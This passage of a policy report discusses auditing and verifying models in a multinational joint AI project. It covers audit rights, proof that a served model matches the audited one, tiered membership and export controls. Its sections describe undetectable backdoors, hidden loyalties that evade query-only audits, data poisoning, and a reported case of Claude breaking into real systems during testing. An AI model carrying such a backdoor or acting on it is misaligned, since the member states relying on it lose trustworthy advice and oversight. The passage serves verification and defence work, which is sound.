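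3. Auditors may test unfinished versions during training, and have four weeks with the finished model before it enters service.
4. The project reserves 1% of its computing power for audits.
5. The joint team sees complete training records and can question staff in private.
6. The custodian keeps every version that auditors have examined, so that another team can repeat a test.
7. A member that disputes a finding, or a refusal of access, can have a different team look again within 14 days.
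8. Weights, code and data stay in the room. A reviewer may remove restricted methods from a report but can't alter its conclusions, and the report must state whether the missing material mattered.

Auditors need enough computing power to run many trials because some failures are rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 trials, an auditor who runs 200 trials has an 18% chance of seeing it. With 3,000 trials, the chance is 95%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 1% reserve would give auditors 1,000 chips.

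Complete records matter because a custodian may not know what it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR and before METR had reported anything, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

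The joint team should also see each report before and after redaction, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Otherwise the team can't judge whether the cuts were fair. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, supported the right to repeat a test when she told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

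To handle disputes, the members could again borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member state demand an inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no state made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because it amounts to a public accusation. Most checking would probably happen through routine audits, which don't imply that anyone has broken the rules.

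These audits would slow the project down. If nine national teams took four weeks each in turn, the last would finish after 36 weeks, so they would have to work at the same time and share the chips. Starting the audits during training would also help, since METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models didn't appear until November. Urgent security fixes should go out at once and be audited afterwards. Small members may struggle to find qualified people, so they could appoint a team together.

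## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

An audit covers only the model that the custodian shows the auditors. The custodian could run a different one to save money or to hide something. It could also give some members weaker answers than others, or serve everyone the audited model after secretly training it to favour one state.

Members would struggle to notice a substitution themselves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging from a model's output alone is unreliable, even when the answers are good. Models also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that substantially worsened answers and went undetected for weeks.

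### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long, that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same fingerprint. The custodian gives every member the fingerprint, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. The auditors recalculate it from the weights in the audit room, which takes about 33 minutes for a two-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second.

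A fingerprint of the audited file prevents the custodian from claiming later that the auditors examined a different one, but it doesn't show which file the servers have loaded. Attestation could show this with little overhead, though, as with sealed copies, whoever controls the building may be able to forge it.

A custodian can also weaken a model without changing its weights, for example by adding hidden instructions to one member's queries or giving the model less time to reason. The custodian should therefore fingerprint the instructions and settings it uses for each member too. If it serves a compressed version of the model, with less precise weights, that version needs its own fingerprint and audit.

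### Re-running a sample of answers

Members can test which weights produced their answers by running some of the queries again:

1. For each query, the custodian records the full input, including any hidden instructions, along with the answer, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. It sends the member a fingerprint of this record with the answer, so it can't edit the record later.
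3. The member's auditors pick records at random and take them to the audit room.
4. A machine there loads the audited weights and checks whether they would have produced the recorded answers.

The member should have a part in choosing the seed. Otherwise the custodian could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best.

The audited model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with random choices turned off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip and on how many other queries it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model, with random choices turned off, answered one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

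Karvonen and colleagues therefore check each token separately. At each position in the recorded answer, the auditors' machine computes which token it would have produced after the same preceding text. The model gives each possible token a score, the seed fixes a random amount to add to each score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. Suppose the machine's totals are 8.31 for "approve" and 8.30 for "reject", but the recorded answer has "reject". Rounding could explain the mismatch. If the total for "reject" were 5.20, a different model or setting would be a much more likely explanation.

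In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. A model typically reads a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one, so re-running 1% of answers would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill.

The tests used models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. On the larger model, a slight change in how randomly it chose words was harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. The audit room should therefore have the same chips as the service. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), special software can remove the differences on one type of chip, but it slows the main calculations by about 20%.

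Another method records traces of the model's internal values as it answers. *TOPLOC* needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in its tests it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute that it can reliably detect compression. They also point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the right model and record the values. The traces therefore show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

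### How many answers to check

If the custodian substitutes 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of containing at least one substitute. This holds whether the service answers 100,000 queries a day or a million.

| Share of answers substituted | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
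| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

The table assumes that every check recognises a substitute. If each check caught only half of them, auditors would need about twice as many.

Random checks work well against a custodian that routinely serves a cheaper model. They would probably miss a custodian that changed ten answers about a single treaty, so members should also re-run the queries that matter most to them.

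Each member needs its own sample. If the custodian substituted 1% of the answers to one of nine equally active members, 300 checks spread across all nine would have only a 28% chance of finding a substitute. With separate samples, each member's auditors also read only their own government's queries.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

Checking an answer by re-running the model requires a machine that can read the weights. The custodian could instead send a member a zero-knowledge proof that the fingerprinted weights produced the answer. The member could check the proof at its own facilities without seeing the weights.

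These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the custodian claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The member picks two random numbers after seeing the claim, say 1 and 10. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives (65, 87), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (239, 543). The claimed product must also give (239, 543), and it does. If the custodian had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 553.

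Using random numbers to check a multiplication of large matrices takes far less work than repeating it, and a false result passes only if the random numbers happen to hide the error. A full proof uses related tests to cover the whole calculation and ties the weights to their fingerprint. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the custodian also masks its numbers so that they don't reveal the weights.

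Two systems from 2026 show how far the technique has come. Anthropic built one, FlashProve, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its costs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other and compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
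| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times per chip | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| What it covers | By default, one token of the answer | The whole answer, including random choices and where it stops |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |

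The overheads aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running its model. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so proving its output takes much less computation than expected for its size.

FlashProve is the better fit for a joint project because it keeps the weights secret. One H100 chip handles about 110 tokens a second, so proving a million 1,024-token requests a day would take about 108 chips. Proving a random 1% of them would take one or two chips. But an optional mode that checks every token of an answer accepts tokens other than the model's first choice, and a shortened answer still passes as a complete one. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the running code matches the protocol it proved correct.

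Both systems avoid the rounding problem by generating proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers. The custodian would have to serve that version, which isn't quite the same model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Auditors would need to test the whole-number version too.

Proofs that need less computation lack some of these guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a few paths through the network, which takes milliseconds. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. But each lightweight proof contains some of the weights, so a custodian couldn't send out many proofs.

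For most purposes, re-running answers in the audit room would be enough, and it would be far cheaper than using zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs would be most useful to a member that can't send auditors often or wants immediate evidence for an important answer.

### Yes-or-no devices in warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its radiation could reveal design secrets. Britain and Norway worked together on an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation inside a closed box and shows only a green or red light.

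Both sides have to trust such a device. The host fears it secretly records the measurements, while the inspectors fear someone has rigged it to show green for a fake. The two sides can design it together, keep it simple and build several copies. The inspectors then choose some at random to take apart and use another for the measurement. If the host had rigged five of ten devices, inspectors who took apart three would miss all the rigged ones one time in 12.

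A joint AI project could use a machine in the audit room that reports only whether each sampled answer matches. Three hundred yes-or-no results contain at most 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, which is too little to leak a meaningful part of the weights. Auditors could mix in answers they had altered themselves, to catch a machine that always reports a match.

That test would miss a machine rigged to approve only particular substitutes, and nobody can take apart an AI chip and check its billions of transistors. Members could reduce the risk by buying two machines from different suppliers and requiring their results to match. The custodian would still need to inspect the machines and control their connections, because the machines would hold readable weights.

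### Re-running parts of the training

Training records can show where the weights came from. The custodian would regularly save a copy of the model during training, called a checkpoint, and immediately send its fingerprint to every member. It would also fingerprint the code, the random seeds and each batch of data in order. Auditors could later choose two checkpoints, repeat the training from the first and check whether the result is close to the second. The last checkpoint has to match the model in use, because otherwise the custodian could add secret training after it.

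Repeating 1% of a training run takes about 1% of the original computing. For the Oxford Blueprint's $2.8 billion run, that would cost at most $28 million. But if the custodian had falsified 10 of 10,000 stretches of a run, checking 100 at random would find at least one falsified stretch only about 10% of the time.

This method is less mature than re-running answers. Jia and colleagues proposed a version called "proof-of-learning" in 2021 and tested it on small image classifiers. Other researchers then found ways to forge the training records, partly by exploiting the tolerance for rounding differences. Those differences can also grow as training continues, so auditors should check short stretches of training.

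With zero-knowledge proofs of training, the custodian would not have to give auditors the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested one such proof on models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the parts of the calculation that it covers took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. A training run on 10 trillion tokens would contain about 20 billion pieces of that size, so the custodian could prove only a tiny sample. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verifying AI development, describes proving which model is running as feasible with current methods, but lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

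Re-running a stretch of training does not reveal poisoned data. If the custodian openly recorded a batch that taught the model to favour one state, the re-run would match the original perfectly. Auditors therefore have to examine the data too, and even a small amount of poisoned data can matter. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

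### Backdoors that testing can't find

Even perfect evidence that the audited model is the one in use doesn't show that the model is safe or loyal. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that some kinds of audit can't detect.

Their first construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input. If it finds one, the model gives whatever result the trainer wants. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Only someone with the trainer's secret key can make a valid signature, so an auditor who sends ordinary queries can't practically find even one input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, a standard assumption in cryptography. Auditors with the weights might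 still notice the extra component.

The second result is more troubling, because the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has both the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal training method but chooses the supposedly random numbers in a special way. The proof covers only certain simple networks, not large language models trained in the usual way, and it relies on a stronger assumption, that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

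The first result rules out any query test that can certify every possible model as free of backdoors. Some real backdoors may still be detectable, since a trainer in a hurry might plant a clumsy one. But simpler backdoors can escape notice too, as hidden behaviours often did in AuditBench. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that models built with a narrow loyalty to a particular person or group could evade audits that relied on queries alone.

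Members can test for obvious favouritism by, for example, giving the model 1,000 trade disputes, swapping the two countries' names in each, and comparing its advice. This would reveal a model that usually favours the host, but probably not one that does so only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

### Supervising training together

If members can't reliably find a hidden loyalty afterwards, they need to make it harder to plant. That means supervising the training from the first day:

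- Staff from at least two states approve every change to the training code and data.
- Members receive the fingerprint of each checkpoint as training proceeds, so nobody can rewrite the history later.
- Members choose the random numbers together. Each picks a number in secret, sends the others its fingerprint, and reveals it once all the fingerprints are in. The project combines the numbers into one seed.
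- Nobody may alter the finished model without repeating this process.

If even one member picks its number honestly, the others can steer the seed only by refusing to reveal a number and forcing everyone to start again. The honest member would see this. The second kind of backdoor depends on the freedom to choose random numbers, which this procedure removes.

Supervision would slow the project and expose training methods to more people, so the supervisors would have to follow the same secrecy rules as the joint audit team. In MacAskill's plan, where companies do the development, the supervisors would have to work inside those companies. They would also need the technical skill to understand what they were approving, since a second signature adds little if the second signer just trusts the first signer's judgment.

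Two states could still collude, and outsiders could plant harmful text on the public internet. For decisions such as whether to sign a treaty, a member should therefore compare the model's advice with advice from an unrelated developer's model, and have its own experts examine any important disagreement.

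## Deciding which members and which models belong in which tier

Audits and proofs can show members which model they are using, but the members still have to agree who gets which model and in what form. A joint project can treat everyone alike, or it can sort its members, its models or their uses into tiers with different access. With tiers, the project doesn't have to apply its strictest rule to everything, but some members get less access than others.

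### Four ways to draw tiers

The project can base its tiers on the member, the model's ability, the model's age or the use. It can rank members by contribution, trust or security.

| Basis for the tier | What it rewards | Whom it offends |
|---|---|---|
| Member's contribution | Money, chips and researchers | Poorer members |
| Trust in the member | A long alliance | Newer allies, who can't change their history |
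| Member's security standard | Investment in protection | Members that can't afford the standard |
| Model's ability | Caution with dangerous models | Agencies that want the strongest model |
| Model's age | Patience | Members whose attackers have newer models |
| Use | Ordinary civilian work | Defence ministries, which have to explain themselves |

Members' contributions are a better basis for dividing votes, computing time and revenue than for granting access to the weights. Members that pay more will expect more in return, but if payment buys access, the copies go to the richest members, whose data centres may be no safer than anyone else's. It is also hard to compare cash with contributions in kind, such as Dutch chip-making machines.

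Ranking members by a security standard is the easiest approach to defend, because members can meet the standard by their own efforts and inspectors can check the result. However, a government with excellent security may still misuse the model. The project therefore has to make a political judgement about whom to admit, and can then use the standard to decide which members may host a copy.

Tiers based on a model's abilities don't single out any state, since a weak model goes to every member and a dangerous one stays with the custodian. But these tiers depend on tests, which can miss some abilities, so a new model should start in the strictest tier and move to less strict ones as results come in.

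Tiers based on use would give a hospital and an army in the same country different access. Filters can't reveal a user's purpose, so these tiers work best for named teams that the custodian has approved in advance.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt by a government to sort countries in this way came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department. It divided the world into three groups:

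- The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally get advanced chips without a licence if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, stayed under the existing strict controls, as did Macau.
- All other countries got a limited allowance of chips.

The rule also put a new control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies based in the top group could receive these weights if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for recipients based elsewhere, reasoning that a single diversion could be extremely harmful and that further spread would be hard to stop. The rule added no restrictions on API access.

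Two exemptions kept the control narrow. It didn't apply to open weights, or to any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there was little reason to steal a model when a better one was free.

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI and MIT estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model of the same ability would need only an eighth as much computing after two years, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, which is well below the threshold.

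Besides American models, the rule covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so it would have applied even to a joint project that left out the United States, such as the one in the Oxford Blueprint. If such a project had trained a model above the threshold, a German company could have held the weights, but a Polish ministry would have needed an American licence and probably wouldn't have got one.

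Only 10 of the EU's 27 countries were in the top group. The other 17 included Poland and Luxembourg, which have since helped launch the European research laboratory EFAI. The European Commission said it was concerned about the limits on some EU members, and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also objected.

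The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies in the middle group could apply for "validated" status by meeting standards for cybersecurity, ownership, staff and suppliers. A validated company got its own chip allowance, which didn't count against its country's. This softened the ranking by trust by giving companies a standard to work towards, but governments could still resent their country's place in the ranking.

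In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said, among other things, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The rule's legal position then stayed unclear for a year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a law firm's note to clients, noted that the bureau hadn't said specifically what would happen to the controls on weights. The bureau sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect,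 although the department was acting as if it weren't.

Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule only in November (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). That presumably ended the control on weights, but chip controls still sort countries into groups. A new rule, in force since 19 November, restored the earlier licensing by country group and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries.

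If a member's tier depended on the host's regulations, a change in those regulations could change the member's tier without a vote by the project. The founding treaty should set the tiers, with a technical annex that the members can amend quickly when a threshold goes out of date.

### Full and partial members

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Centre for Future Generations' European project might divide its membership. Full members would have votes and access to the models that need the most protection. Partial members would have access only to less sensitive work, such as cloud products and basic research. Both would contribute funding, with full members paying substantially more. Both would also have to meet criteria set in advance, which might include democracy and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members.

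The founders would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A country that wanted to join later would deal mainly with one existing member, its "champion", before the others voted. Decisions on how to expand could need a large majority of all full members and a separate large majority of the founders.

Partial membership is a sensible way to admit countries not yet trusted with the weights, but it bundles too many rights together. A partial member would have no vote, and the description doesn't mention any way for it to check the model its hospitals rely on. The project could reserve votes and sealed copies for full members but let every paying member send auditors or use the joint audit team.

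Withholding access also gives power over poorer members. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that tying benefits to safety rules could encourage states to follow them. They also warn that powerful states could use the same benefits to push weaker ones into unrelated policies. Published criteria would make that harder, because a member that had met them could show that it was refused access for political reasons.

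### How long withholding a model buys anything

Assigning models to tiers by age appeals to members on both sides of the argument about openness. The newest model remains restricted, while older ones go to partial members or to the public. The delay is useful only while outsiders can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how many months leading open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The open models therefore trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

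If a joint project's model matched the best closed ones, withholding the weights for a year would do little to limit hacking in the last five to eight months of that year. A project three months behind the leading companies would lead open models by only one to four months, and one six months behind might have no lead at all. Being that far behind is a real possibility for a group of mid-sized economies.

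The gap also varies with the test and the model. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. In July, the two institutes jointly tested a newer open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

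AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the big jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. With a gap of four to seven months, open models would catch up between August and November, but Kimi K3's results in July suggest it could take longer. The estimate also covers only hacking, so a project can't use it to decide how long to withhold a model that could help with biological weapons.

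Members can't control how fast open models catch up with the project's. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and argues that the United States should release safer ones so that users have an alternative. A joint project could make the same argument for releasing its older models, if their safeguards were harder to remove than those of the open models already available.

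A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for organisations with the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If partial members received a model three months after full members, they would have only one to four months left to fix theirs. Any delay for partial members should therefore apply to the weights, and their cyber-defence teams should get API access on the first day.

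The Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and a similar comparison would be a better way to time releases than a fixed schedule. But the rule relied on a combined score from widely used tests, which could hide a dangerous strength. A joint project could instead wait until open models matched its own on each dangerous ability. It should also wait until no member used the model for important work, because published weights would help attackers find flaws in any service still running on it.

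In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose basing release on evidence of safety instead of a model's age. Most models could be open. Researchers with checked credentials could apply to download riskier ones, much as they do for medical data from the UK Biobank, and others could experiment in an environment that hides the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without those models.

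Evidence that a model is safe is a better standard than the model's age, but letting approved researchers download weights has the same weaknesses as giving members full copies. A joint project should offer access to its strongest models only through an environment that hides the weights.

### Promotion, demotion and exit

Promotion should be close to automatic. A member whose site passes inspection gets the sealed copy the rules promise, and a refusal needs reasons that a panel from several states can review. Otherwise, existing members could hold a newcomer back to keep their own advantage.

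If nine founders admitted a tenth member, they would also have to replace all the shares of their split keys, because a two-thirds threshold would rise from six members to seven. The entry fee can be fairly small, because old models soon lose their value. If the current model cost $2.8 billion to train, a tenth member paying an equal share would owe $280 million and nothing for earlier generations.

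Petropoulos and colleagues suggest escalating penalties for members that break the rules, from a temporary loss of votes, through restricted access to sensitive technology, to expulsion. A member could be expelled, for example, for passing on technology without permission. The accused member shouldn't vote on its own case.

How well these penalties work depends on what the member already has:

| What a departing member holds | What the project can do | What the member keeps |
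|---|---|---|
| API account | Close it | Saved answers, and any model trained on them |
| Sealed copy | Stop renewing its permit | An encrypted file, useless if the seal has held |
| Key share | Issue new shares to the others | An old share, harmless if enough of the others destroy theirs |
| Full copy | Withhold later models | A working model |
| Research secrets | Stop sharing new findings | Whatever its researchers remember |

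Expulsion is a weaker threat against a member with a full copy of a model than against one with API-only access, because the expelled member could keep using its copy. It would also no longer have to admit inspectors, so the project could lose the ability to monitor the copy just when it had most reason to worry about it. Temporary penalties may be safer for members with full copies.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, shows what can happen when a member leaves a shared technology project. Britain had put more than £1 billion into Galileo, and a company in Surrey had assembled the navigation equipment for most of the satellites. After the Brexit vote, the EU excluded Britain from secure work on Galileo's encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, under rules that Britain had helped to write. The EU could withhold the signal because it controlled the keys, but British engineers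 kept their knowledge. Britain considered building its own system, which would have cost several billion pounds, but dropped the plan in 2020.

A former member of an AI project might give up for the same reason. But it could also take its knowledge to a rival project with more money, and it would need no satellites.

Long commitments reduce the risk of a sudden exit. Petropoulos and colleagues point to CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding. Seven years is a long time in AI, so members would probably want the right to leave earlier if the host broke the treaty. The project could require a year's notice, as the Almelo treaty does, but stop sharing new research secrets the day it receives notice. The departing member could keep its API access through the notice period to give hospitals and ministries time to switch.

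### Three packages for three members

The table compares three complete packages. Under "copies", every member gets readable weights. Under "API", the custodian runs the model in the host state and members may audit it. Under "sealed", members run sealed copies at home and jointly control both the key to the readable weights and the permits the copies need to keep running. The row on proliferation covers the risk each member faces or adds. Judgments marked "E" rest mainly on a documented event, test or technical fact, and the others are informed guesses.

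| Test and package | Host state | Large contributor | Small late joiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-in: copies | Low: it gives up its hold over its partners | High: nobody can switch off its copy (E) | Medium: it gains independence but may lack chips |
| Buy-in: API | High: it keeps control, as it did with the F-35's source code (E) | Low unless a treaty binds the host: the June 2026 suspension showed the danger (E) | Medium: access is cheap, but there is no fallback |
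| Buy-in: sealed | Medium: partners can't read the weights but share the keys | Fairly high: France accepted sealed centrifuges with a right to supplies (E) | Medium: it gets a model at home but must admit foreign guards |
| Verification: copies | Poor: it can't tell whether partners copied the file (E) | Good for the model, poor for partners' use of it (E) | Fair: it has the weights but perhaps too few testers |
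| Verification: API | Good: logs show how members use the model (E) | Fairly good: auditors see the weights but can miss hidden behaviour (E) | Fair: it relies on the joint audit team |
| Verification: sealed | Fair: a member that controls the building may forge attestation (E) | Fair: it can check the software but needs an audit for the weights | Fair: it needs the joint team's help |
| Speed: copies | Fast: its site is ready first | Slow at first: it has to build a highly secure site (E) | Slowest: it waits until its site passes inspection |
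| Speed: API | Fast | Fast: one update reaches everyone (E) | Fast once terms are settled, but ENISA waited three months (E) |
| Speed: sealed | Medium: updates need more testing | Medium: sealing costs little capacity (E), but repairs wait for cleared staff | Slow: few servers can't justify resident technicians |
| Proliferation: copies | High: it depends on its weakest partner | High, though a copy may prevent a rival project | Highest: it adds a site without preventing a rival |
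| Proliferation: API | Low: there is one site to guard | Medium: heavy use can hide distillation (E) | Low to medium: it sends less traffic but may resell access |
| Proliferation: sealed | Medium: its partners' seals may fail | Medium to high: attacks on protected servers cost under $1,000 (E) | Medium to high: it may also have less experience of guarding secrets |

The API package does best on speed and proliferation for all three members. Its weak point is the large contributor's buy-in, which could decide whether the project exists. Giving every member copies would satisfy that contributor but would probably drive away the host. The evidence on buy-in comes from centrifuges, fighter jets and a company's products, so it is weaker than the evidence on distillation or hardware attacks.

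Sealed copies are the natural compromise because no member's buy-in is rated "low" under them. But their rating depends on chips that a determined government can defeat today. If the seals failed at several sites, the result would be much the same as giving every member an unsealed copy, which the members had not agreed to do.

The three members don't need the same package. A late joiner could start with the API and the joint audit team while a large contributor hosted a sealed copy under guard. This arrangement would be easier to accept if the late joiner could earn a sealed copy by meeting the same security standard, and if the host's own ministries had to use a sealed copy too.
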